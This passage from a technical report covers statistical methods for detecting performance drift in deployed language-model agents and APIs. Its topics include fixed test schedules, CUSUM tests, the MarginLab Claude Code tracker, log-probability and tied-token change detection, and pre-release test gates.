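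The proof covers few deployed models. Its exact counterpart in AI is a model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own output, with α equal to 1/T. Here T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. The experiments used a two-layer network with a vocabulary of 50 words. According to the paper, slowing down can give warning in systems with linear feedback. The proof does not apply to an ordinary deployed model, because its weights are fixed. An agent that rewrites its own memory has a similar feedback loop, but the proof would apply only if its updates followed the same kind of equation.

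### Calculating when an answer turns bad

The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo try to calculate the tipping point directly. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derived a formula for a single attention head, the component that decides how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, developed an approximate version for whole models. If the vectors A, B and D represent the prompt, good output and bad output, the number of good outputs before the first bad one is

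n* = w_A(A·B − A·D) / [w_B(B·D − B·B)],

rounded up. The weights w_A and w_B describe how much attention the model pays to the prompt and to each good output. The numerator is the prompt's pull towards good output, and the denominator is the pull of each good output towards bad output. If both are positive, the pull towards bad output builds up until it wins. With equal weights, a prompt pull of 0.65 and a pull of 0.1 from each good output, n* is 6.5, so the output turns bad after seven good outputs. A reader would see nothing wrong until then.

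They tested the formula on 18 combinations of prompts and small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. It correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 16 of them, compared with 13 for always predicting immediate tipping. Huo and Johnson (2026) extended the theory to many layers in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* and predicted 19 of 21 cases correctly, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Telling immediate from delayed tipping is much easier than predicting exactly where in a long answer tipping will occur.

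*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes tracking the sign of C·(D − B), where C represents the conversation so far. The operator needs access to the model's internal vectors and must define good and bad output in advance with sample phrases. Such measures can fail on negated sentences. For example, "The Earth is not flat" is a good answer, but its vector lies close to those of bad answers. The models tested are much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and Huo and Johnson say that their mechanism doesn't explain every kind of failure.

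### General and specific signals

Counting tokens gave the most useful warning in these studies, because the operator knew both what was growing and its limit. Nobody knows what value of ρ is too high for a given agent. Like token counting, Wang's rule depended on knowing how the collapse worked, and it performed better than randomness alone. Another specific warning sign appeared in Song and Cai's agents, whose records of the world usually went wrong about two steps before their actions did.

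Knowing how a failure happens doesn't guarantee a timely warning. De Negri and colleagues trained probes for one precisely defined failure, and most of their alarms on Mistral still came late. A specific signal also covers only the failure it was designed for. A token counter won't detect a faulty update, and a probe for loops may be useless for detecting harmful answers. People often have to see a failure before they can design or calibrate a signal for it, so the first failure of a new kind may come without warning. Wang needed four collapses to set the thresholds, and De Negri and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds of loops.

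General signals are attractive because they might detect failures that nobody has anticipated. These studies give little evidence that they can, but don't refute it, because none of them tracked the variance and autocorrelation of a deployed agent's scores through a collapse.

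## What a fixed evaluation schedule can and cannot catch

General warning signals have not yet been shown to work on deployed agents, so most operators test at regular intervals instead. They can calculate much of what a schedule will catch from the time between tests, the number of tasks in each test, and the size and duration of the performance drop.

### Faults that fall between tests

Suppose an operator tests a service every T days, and each test detects any fault active at that moment. A lasting step change is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests. Detection therefore takes T/2 days on average and T days at worst. With a test every 30 days, users have the broken version for an average of 15 days.

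If tests run every T days and a fault ends by itself after d days, where d is less than T, a test can catch the fault only if the fault begins in the d days before that test. The probability of this is d/T. A weekly test would run during a four-day fault, such as the length limit in Claude Code in April 2026, 57 percent of the time, and during a 16-hour fault, such as Grok's obsolete instructions, about 10 percent of the time.

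Catching a fault doesn't undo the harm it has already done. When a weekly test catches a four-day fault, the fault has been present for two days on average. Even if the operator repairs it at once, weekly tests prevent an average of only d²/(2T) = 1.1 of the four days, or 29 percent, where d is the fault's length and T is the time between tests. This average includes faults that the tests miss. Daily tests would prevent an average of 3.5 days.

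The hour of the test can matter too. Some users of Claude Code suspect that it gets worse in the European afternoon, when Americans start work. A test at six every morning couldn't show whether they are right, but a test at a random hour each day could. Choosing the days at random as well would be worse, because the tests would sometimes cluster and leave long gaps. The chance that a test falls within a four-day fault is 57 percent with evenly spaced weekly tests, and 44 percent with tests at completely random times that average one a week.

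### How many tasks a test needs

Real tests also miss faults that are active, because scores vary by chance. If an agent passes each task with probability p, its score over n tasks has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 58 percent, the standard error is 7 points. About 95 percent of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 14 points, of the true rate. An agent that hasn't changed can therefore score 46 percent one day and 70 percent the next.

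The power of a test is its probability of flagging a drop of a given size. Suppose the operator flags any score more than 1.96 standard errors from a known baseline. For 80 percent power, the true drop has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in all, so that four fifths of the scores land beyond the threshold. Solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ²,

where δ is the drop. The table uses a baseline of 58 percent.

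| Drop in pass rate | Tasks for 80% power | Days at 50 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 | 1 |
| 10 points | 190 | 4 |
| 5 points | 770 | 15 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 42 |
| 1 point | 19,000 | 380 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many tasks. The length limit in Claude Code lowered the score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3 percent. If that means 3 percentage points, an outsider running 50 tasks a day during the four days the limit was in place would have had a 14 percent chance of detecting the drop, even after pooling all 200 results.

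*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before commissioning an evaluation, and warns against paying to detect differences too small to affect any decision. For example, an operator who would not roll back an update over a one-point loss does not need 19,000 tasks to detect one.

The formula treats the baseline as known exactly, but operators usually have to estimate it from earlier tests, which adds error. If the baseline comes from as many tasks as the new score, each needs twice the number in the table, or about 4,200 tasks for a 3-point drop. If the baseline comes from fewer than 2,100 tasks, no number of later tests can give 80 percent power to detect a drop that small, because they don't reduce the error in the baseline.

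Repeating the same tasks in every round reduces the noise, since some tasks nearly always pass and others nearly always fail. If half the tasks pass 90 percent of the time and the rest 26 percent, the average is still 58, but the margin of error for 50 tasks shrinks from 14 to 10 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeated runs of whole benchmarks. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine full runs per agent for 80 percent power and 15 for 95 percent.

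Correlation between results increases the noise. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), on auditing the brands that language models recommend, points out that repeated queries to one version of a model are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of queries. An overloaded server, for instance, can spoil many tasks in the same round. If the correlation between any two of the n results is ρ, the effective sample size is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Even with ρ = 0.02, 50 tasks give only about as much information as 25 independent ones.

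### The MarginLab tracker

MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the companies that build leading models, runs such a schedule. Every day it gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a collection of programming problems. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it set up the tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 report on Anthropic's own infrastructure bugs. The tracker uses the ordinary command-line version of Claude Code without a custom harness, so its scores reflect Anthropic's harness updates. It also always uses the latest release and the best available model, according to the description qwesr123 quotes in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. It therefore needs a new baseline whenever Anthropic releases a better model.

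The tracker pools its results by week and by month. To count as statistically significant, a change must reach 13.8 points with a day's 50 results, 4.8 points with a week's 350 and 2.3 points with four weeks' 1,400. The last two thresholds are slightly lower than the 5.2 and 2.6 points that the simple formula gives for a pass rate of 58 percent. If the true drop exactly equals the threshold, the tracker misses it half the time. To be detected 80 percent of the time, a drop must be about 1.4 times the threshold, which is roughly 20 points for a day, 7 for a week and 3.3 for four weeks.

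In late January 2026 the tracker reported a statistically significant drop of about 4 points over the past month. This set off a long argument on the forum Hacker News, which frontpage reproduces. Thariq, from the Claude Code team, replied that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th.

A two-day fault can't explain the monthly figure, though the reply seemed to vindicate the tracker. The tracker's graph began on 8 January, so by the 29th it covered about 22 days and 1,100 results. To lower the 22-day average by 4 points, the fault would have had to lower the score by 44 points on each of the two days. Most of the reported drop must have had another cause or been chance.

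How easily chance could explain the drop depends on how precisely the baseline was known. If MarginLab had known the true earlier pass rate exactly, a 4-point difference over 1,100 results would have a p-value of 0.007. If it had estimated the baseline from another 1,100 results, the p-value would be 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. One commenter objected that the tracker seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one of the two pass rates. Another asked why the graph started on 8 January, since an unusually good first week would make later results look like a decline.

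The commenter ofirpress, who co-authored the related test SWE-bench, thought 50 tasks once a day were too few and would have run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would produce 1,500 to 3,000 results a day, enough to detect a 3-point drop in a day or two. MarginLab said its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or about $2.50 each, and it reduced this by using a $200-a-month subscription. At API prices, the larger schedule would cost about $3,750 to $7,500 a day, which is a serious obstacle.

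ofirpress also wanted to average out random disturbances such as overloaded servers. Others replied that users suffer from overloaded servers too, so a tracker should include the effect. Both are right about different questions. Averaging over the day gives a better estimate of overall quality, while separate scores for each hour would be needed to test the suspicion about European afternoons, and each of those scores would be noisier. A further suggestion was to run an unchanging open model on the same tasks. If both scores fell together, the test itself would be the likely culprit.

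A smaller tracker, *Did They Nerf Claude?*, asks Claude 50 science questions per run through an ordinary subscription. Its developer removed 21 runs from the record because they had hit usage limits or partial service failures. This keeps the remaining scores comparable, but if answers also get worse during such failures, the record will omit the runs most likely to show it.

### Adding up small drops

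Testing an unchanged service every day at a fixed 5 percent significance level, the usual standard, would produce about 18 false alarms a year, half of them apparent drops in performance. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) discusses this problem and also points out that, with enough data, a test will detect even a fall from 95 to 94.9 percent. The paper's method controls false alarms over the whole monitoring period and ignores any change smaller than a tolerance the operator sets.

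A stricter daily threshold would reduce false alarms, but at the price of missing small drops for months. Each day's test ignores what the earlier ones found, so ten slightly low scores in a row count for nothing. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which statisticians have used since the 1950s, adds them up:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (b − xₜ) − k).

Here b is the baseline, xₜ is the score on day t and k is a small allowance. The sum starts at zero, and exceeding a threshold h sets off the alarm. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best allowance as half the drop that the operator wants to detect, so k is 1.5 for a 3-point drop. With a baseline of 58, scores of 50, 60 and 48 take the sum to 6.5, then 3, then 11.5. On average, the sum loses 1.5 points a day while the service is healthy, so it keeps returning to zero, and gains 1.5 a day after a 3-point drop.

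The choice of h determines the rate of false alarms and the delay before a correct one. The table gives approximate average delays for 50 tasks a day and a baseline of 58 percent. The last row is for an operator who looks only at each day's score and raises an alarm when it is at least 19 points below the baseline.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Delay, 3-point drop | Delay, 10-point drop | Delay, 20-point drop |
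|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 32 | 3 months | 17 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| CUSUM, h = 51 | 1 year | 29 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| CUSUM, h = 76 | 5 years | 45 days | 10 days | 4 days |
| Single day's score | 1 year | 106 days | 11 days | 2 days |

With one false alarm a year, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) detects a 3-point drop in about a month, while the single-day rule takes three and a half. The single-day rule is slightly faster for a 20-point drop, so it makes sense to run both and accept a few more false alarms. Neither can detect a 3-point fault that lasts four days, except by luck. A cleverer test could not remove this limit. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, when false alarms are rare, the CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest any rule can achieve with the same false-alarm rate.

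That guarantee depends on the operator knowing how scores are distributed before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) shows how much a wrong assumption can delay detection. It used CUSUM tests to detect when a language model starts making things up within an answer. The theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A version based on a simple bell-shaped distribution took 41 tokens, while one that learned the distribution from examples took 11 to 13 for the onsets it caught.

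The test also needs a period of normal performance for comparison. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models lost accuracy within the first 20 turns of a conversation, before any detector had collected reference data. Operators can rarely measure a live system's accuracy, so the study also tested substitute measures computed from the replies. Some of these rose while accuracy fell, because the failing models' replies became more alike and stayed coherent. An alarm triggered by a drop in one of these measures would have missed the decline.

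Since a cumulative sum keeps the evidence from small rounds, an operator loses little by dividing a weekly test into daily ones. If a fault lasts four days and lowers the score by 20 points, a weekly round of 350 tasks would almost certainly reveal it if the round took place during those days, but there is only a 57 percent chance that it would. Seven daily rounds of 50 tasks, with the threshold raised to keep the same number of false alarms a year, would catch the fault 97 percent of the time at the same cost per task. Large rounds make sense mainly when each one has a high fixed cost, such as setting up machines or paying people to grade the answers.

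### What the test set leaves out

A fault that affects only some users is diluted in the average. For example, a fault might halve the pass rate, from 58 to 29 percent, in a tenth of the traffic. If the test tasks have the same mixture as the traffic, the average falls by 2.9 points, and the operator needs about 2,300 tasks to detect the drop, compared with 22 if all the tasks come from the affected tenth.

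Dividing the tasks into groups helps even if the operator doesn't know in advance which tenth will break. With ten groups and a stricter threshold to allow for ten comparisons, 37 tasks per group are enough to detect the fault, or 370 in all. This works because the fault is concentrated, and dividing the tasks would gain nothing if every group lost 2.9 points. The tasks also have to be grouped by factors that can determine where the service fails, such as server type, session length or cloud provider, and a benchmark's own categories may not match any of these.

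A test set that never triggers a fault will miss it no matter how often the tests are run, as happened with Anthropic's caching bug. The remedy is to add a new kind of task, and one is often enough.

The chance that a schedule catches a short fault is the product of three probabilities: that a test runs while the fault is active, that the tasks trigger the fault, and that the score falls far enough to stand out. If a fault lasts four days and lowers the score by 3 points, and the operator runs 350 tasks once a week, the first probability is 57 percent and the third is about 21 percent. If the operator assumes a 50 percent chance that the tasks trigger the fault, the chance of catching it is 6 percent. Daily testing would raise the first probability to 100 percent but would not raise the other two.

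### Rare disasters

If a disaster, such as an agent deleting a user's files, has probability p in each session, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 percent when pn is 3. After n clean tests, an operator can therefore be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n.

After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1 percent. Ruling out a disastrous failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would take 300,000 clean tests. At MarginLab's pace of 50 a day, that would take more than 16 years, and at $2.50 a task it would cost $750,000. Any update to the model or harness in the meantime could change the rate, and the count would then have to restart. The tests must also resemble real use, since clean results on harmless tasks are not evidence of how the model behaves on dangerous ones.

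Detecting a change in how often a rare harm occurs is even harder. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives unsafe answers to 1 percent of prompts and a successor that halves the rate. Telling them apart with 80 percent power in a two-sided test takes about 4,670 prompts per model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, the power is only 23 percent. Yet if a model gave no unsafe answers to those 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.6 percent. A test set that is large enough to show that a model's rate is below some limit may therefore still be too small to show that the rate has changed.

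### The interval that costs least

More frequent tests cost more but shorten the time that users spend with a broken service. If a test costs c, failures occur at a rate of q per day, and each day of undetected failure costs L, a schedule with interval T has an average daily cost of

c/T + qLT/2.

The first term is the cost of testing. The second is the failure rate multiplied by the loss from an average delay of T/2. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + qL/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

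T* = √(2c/(qL)).

Suppose a test costs $125, like a day of MarginLab's testing, the model fails twice a year, and each failure costs $1,000 a day. Then q is 2/365 and T* is 6.8 days, about a week.

| Interval | Tests, per year | Losses, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $45,600 | $1,000 | $46,600 |
| 3 days | $15,200 | $3,000 | $18,200 |
| 7 days | $6,500 | $7,000 | $13,500 |
| 14 days | $3,300 | $14,000 | $17,300 |
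| 30 days | $1,500 | $30,000 | $31,500 |
| 90 days | $500 | $90,000 | $90,500 |

The total cost changes slowly near its minimum, so an interval twice as long as the best one costs only 25 percent more. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, so an operator who overestimates the loss by a factor of four will test only twice as often as necessary. But losses differ by much more than that between services. The best interval is three weeks for a loss of $100 a day and 16 hours for a loss of $100,000 a day.

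The formula assumes that failures start at random times, cost the same every day and continue until a test finds them. It also assumes that repairs are immediate, false alarms cost nothing and every test detects every failure. The last assumption is the least realistic here, because $125 buys only 50 tasks. If each test detects a failure with probability r, independently of the others, the average delay before detection is T(1/r − 1/2). For a 20-point drop, r is 0.82 and the best interval shortens only a little, to 5.6 days. For a 3-point drop, r is about 0.06, and weekly tests would take 15 weeks on average to detect it. An operator who cares about small drops should pay for more tasks and combine results across tests instead of relying on the formula.

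It also leaves out the users, who were the first to notice most of the faults in the incident reports. Suppose they reliably report every failure after D days. If T is longer than D, a test finds the failure first with probability D/T, and when it does, it finds it D/2 days sooner on average. The saving is qLD²/(2T) a day and the cost is c/T, so testing pays only if D is longer than √(2c/(qL)), which equals T*. In the example, scheduled tests cost more than they save for any failure that users would report within 6.8 days. They are worthwhile for faults that people take weeks to recognise, which tend to be subtle and so need large tests. This calculation leaves out the cost of complaints, though, and a company that relies on its customers to find faults may lose some of those customers.

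### The inspection rule in reliability engineering

Engineers who maintain aircraft and machinery faced the same question decades earlier, and came to base inspections on how a part fails rather than how often it fails. Reliamag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals* traces the idea to a 1978 guide to reliability-centred maintenance. The P-F interval is the time between when a developing failure becomes detectable (P) and when the part no longer does its job (F). For a crack in a wing, it is the time the crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a size that makes the wing unsafe.

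The usual guidance is to inspect at half the P-F interval. If inspections are perfect, engineers then find every developing failure with at least half the interval left for repairs. Reliabilityweb's *rcm on condition task interval determination* gives two reasons to inspect more often: the failure would be dangerous or very costly, or the inspection might miss it. If an inspection finds a developing failure with probability r, then m inspections within the P-F interval find it with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵐ. Two inspections catch 96 percent of failures when r = 0.8 but 75 percent when r = 0.5, and at that lower rate it takes five inspections to exceed 95 percent.

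The failure rate q doesn't appear in this rule. In a maintenance guide for its facilities, NASA likewise warns against basing maintenance intervals on the average time between failures, because an average doesn't show how age affects reliability. A service that fails twice a year may need a check every six hours if its failures take twelve hours to develop. The cost formula uses q to calculate how much testing is worth paying for when each test can only shorten the damage.

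When a model's quality declines before it becomes unacceptable, P depends on the size of the test. Suppose a service has weekly pass rates of 90, 88, 84 and 79 percent, and is no longer useful below 80. A test of about 1,900 tasks would detect the fall to 88, roughly two weeks before the failure, so under the rule, the operator would run it weekly. A test of 220 tasks would not detect the decline until the rate fell to 84, a week before the failure, so the operator would have to run it every three or four days. The smaller test uses less than a quarter as many tasks per week but gives half the warning.

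Mechanics know a bearing's P-F interval, the time between the first detectable sign of failure and the failure itself, because they have watched many bearings wear out. Few operators have seen the same agent fail in the same way more than once or twice, so they would have to guess the interval, or calculate it if something measurable is approaching a known limit, such as a memory that is filling the context window. When performance collapses in a single step, the first detectable sign is the failure itself, so the interval is zero.

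## Checks that run continuously or at every change

Even when a failure is sudden, an operator can shorten it with checks light enough to run every hour or on every request. Testing each update before release can also stop some failures from reaching users. Most of these checks measure something other than quality, such as whether outputs have changed or how long a run has lasted, so an alarm is often only a reason to run a proper quality test.

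### One token an hour

A business that uses a language model over the internet usually relies on the provider to announce changes, but can also check for them itself. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability before choosing the next one, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested for changes by sending the model the letter "x", asking for one token in reply and recording its log-probabilities.

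The numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Providers process many users' requests together, and the mixture of requests slightly affects the arithmetic, as does the chip that handles them. The test therefore compares averages from two periods. If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods, and m different tokens appear, the test statistic is

S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

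Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.50, −1.80 and −3.10 in one period and −0.56, −1.71 and −3.25 in the next. The differences are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, so their average, S, is 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, the program repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two random groups and computes S each time. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 give an S of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.003. This permutation test needs no assumption about how the numbers fluctuate.

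Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made these versions by training the models a little further, adding noise to their weights or deleting some of the weights. The method separated altered from unaltered models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method that asks 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares longer answers to 25 prompts. The confidence intervals of the best two overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking is its cost. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks with it cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer answers.

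These prices cover one round of questions an hour. The trial compared ten rounds with ten others, so an operator who spends $0.14 a year would get the alarm some hours after the change. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that alters the weights far less than ordinary training.

### How often providers change their models

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes.

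| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Changes found | Years of observation, all endpoints | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
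| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

The count and the table include only large changes, not the subtler kind that the method could detect in the trial. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0, meaning the tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The program compared each day's 24 readings with the previous day's, so S reached its full size only a day after a change.

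The rates for single providers are rough estimates. One change to a provider's servers can affect several endpoints at once, and two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model. Even if endpoints changed independently, seeing no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 years of observation would be consistent with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year.

Nobody has confirmed what most of the changes were. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A provider can alter the copy it runs, even though users might expect these models to be the most stable.

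The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23 percent of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check impossible there. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test question and return a stored copy of the old reply.

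### Questions with two nearly tied answers

A later method, B3IT, needs only the model's text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for inputs to which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens. At a low sampling temperature T, these inputs are extremely sensitive to small changes. If only two tokens matter and the model's raw score for one exceeds its score for the other by Δ, the model picks the higher-scoring token with probability

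P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

If the scores are tied, Δ is 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose a tiny change to the model moves Δ to 0.05. At T = 1, P rises only to 51 percent, and detecting the difference reliably would take about 12,500 replies. At T = 0.01, P rises to 99.3 percent, so a few replies are enough. If an input's scores started 2 points apart, the change would be undetectable at that temperature, because the leading token would be chosen almost every time both before and after.

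Exact ties should almost never occur, but limited numerical precision and the fluctuations in the arithmetic create them in practice. The program finds them by sending random one-token inputs three times each at zero temperature and keeping the inputs that produce more than one answer. It then collects 50 reference replies to each of five of these inputs. Every later check sends each of the five inputs three times. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model will give three identical replies to all five inputs only about once in a thousand checks.

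In tests on altered versions of nine open models, B3IT detected the changes with an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also uses only text output had an AUROC of 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The researchers searched for usable inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one on 78 percent of the endpoints. On some of these, the model had to reason before answering, which makes each check more expensive. The method could not work on two endpoints because the provider hides the reasoning, so the tester never sees the model's first token.

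The monitoring itself covered 53 endpoints from an earlier list, once a day for 23 days. It found eight changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. With only eight changes the rate is uncertain, and the earlier list was a different set of endpoints. Together AI, a provider, confirms one of the eight in its public changelog. On 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one, so a customer who didn't read the changelog would have had a different model under the old name. The analysis counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so it would have excluded a fault like the two-day one in Claude Code in January 2026.

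### A change is not a decline

Neither method shows whether a model has become better or worse. On one Chutes endpoint, the log-probabilities stayed the same but the tokens' text changed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that turns tokens into text. If a provider moved a model to new chips, the alarm would be the same as for a serious fault, even if users noticed no difference in the model's answers.

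The alarm is still useful for deciding when to pay for a quality test. Detecting a 3-point drop takes about 2,100 tasks, or $5,250 at MarginLab's API price of $2.50 a task. At 0.86 alarms a year, an operator who has a precise baseline and runs that test only after an alarm would spend about $4,500 a year. Running 50 tasks every day would cost about ten times as much.

Log-probability tracking saves money but leaves a large gap in coverage, because an agent can fail while its model stays the same. All three Claude Code faults of spring 2026 were in the harness, so a log-probability tracker connected to the models would not have detected them. Operators should therefore also record the agent's exact prompt, tool descriptions and settings, and have a program report any change, which costs almost nothing. Even this would not detect a context window filling up or users bringing harder work.

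Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect this way. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic initially sent 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. A tracker that sends one request an hour would have encountered the fault about once every five days, and averaging would have hidden a single odd reading.

### Disagreement as an alarm

For conventional prediction models, the true outcomes often arrive too late for a timely alarm. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes tracking how much each input contributes to the predictions instead, since a shift in the inputs matters only if it affects the predictions.

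Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models for the same purpose. Many versions of a model can fit the training data about equally well. They give similar predictions for familiar inputs, but may diverge on inputs that the training data say little about. Their method, D3M, turns this into an alarm:

1. During training, the last layer of a neural network learns a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.
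2. For a batch of inputs, the program draws 5,000 sets of predictions from that range. It counts how often each set disagrees with the model's main predictions and keeps the highest rate.
3. Before deployment, it repeats this on 1,000 batches of familiar data to learn how high the rate normally gets.
4. In use, it raises an alarm when a new batch exceeds, say, 95 percent of those normal rates.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in the half-years that followed, and D3M raised few alarms even though the patients had changed somewhat. The researchers then trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Accuracy fell, and both D3M and the rival methods detected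 the shift. D3M's main advantage in these tests was therefore that it raised few alarms when the shift was harmless.

The age test was easy because the death rate was 0.8 percent in the younger group and 7.8 percent in the older group, a difference few hospitals would miss. The researchers also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the harmful shifts in their experiments, whereas an operator has to choose the settings before knowing what the shift will be.

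D3M was unreliable on small batches. On heart-disease data from new hospitals, where the model was known to do worse, it flagged 25 percent of batches of 20 patients, 69 percent of batches of 50 and 99 percent of batches of 200. A clinic with ten patients a day would need 20 days to collect a batch of 200.

D3M's guarantees also assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same. If a new treatment halves patients' death rate without changing how their records look, every version of the model will keep predicting the old risk, and their predictions will agree. The versions also share everything except the last layer, so they can all make the same error.

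Simple data checks can be faster than any of this. If a supplier swaps the day and month in a date feed, a check for invalid dates has less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing the error in a sample of ten random dates.

### Tests before an update

The owner of a service knows when it is about to release a new prompt, tool or model, and can test the change before users are exposed to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) advises operators to write down what the service must do, sort the test tasks by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and block any update that falls short in any category. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its database tasks, produce correctly formatted data every time and have no security violations. Because each category has its own threshold, an update that improves database code is still blocked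 if it breaks formatting.

Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, while tasks that required strictly formatted data broke more often. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but the same prompts gave different results in repeated runs, so chance is at least as plausible.

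They admit that they set their thresholds by intuition, and with small tests such thresholds can pass models that should fail and fail models that should pass. A model that formats its output correctly 99 percent of the time would pass a 25-prompt test with no errors allowed 78 percent of the time, but a 300-prompt test under the same rule only 5 percent of the time. A gate that requires more than 95 passes out of 100 will reject a model with a true pass rate of 96 percent more than a third of the time.

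A gate also can't block a change that the provider makes without notice. The operator has to use a fixed version of the model, if the provider offers one, or rely on change detection and run the same tests after an alarm. Even when a change does go through the gate, the gate can miss a drop in performance that its tasks don't cover. Anthropic's pre-release tests of its length limit for Claude Code, for example, were too narrow to reveal the drop.

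### Running the same tests every day

Yellow.ai, which sells customer-service agents, reruns such tests daily. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes the system. A language model turns a client's written requirements into test conversations, 52 per agent on average, in which the customer's lines and the tools' replies are fixed in advance. Another call to a language model judges whether the agent followed the required steps, such as checking a customer's identity before cancelling a subscription. If a test fails, PRISM rewrites the part of the prompt that seems responsible and gives the operator the new version to review.

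Over 21 days, 35 agents went through 735 daily test runs. Seven runs, from four agents, found a failure, and PRISM repaired each failure within 24 hours. The other 99 percent of runs found no failure. Chaitanya and Gundakaram, who work for Yellow.ai, call that figure production reliability, though it doesn't measure how real conversations went.

The seven failures may not have been drift either. At 52 tests a run, the agents went through about 38,000 test conversations. If each had a 1 in 5,400 chance of failing at random, about seven runs would fail by chance alone. Repeating the failed tests several times before changing the prompt would help separate drift from chance. The study also had no independent record of drift, so it can't show how many problems the tests missed. The tests use fixed tool replies, so they won't reveal a real tool that has started to fail.

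### Gradual rollout with a comparison group

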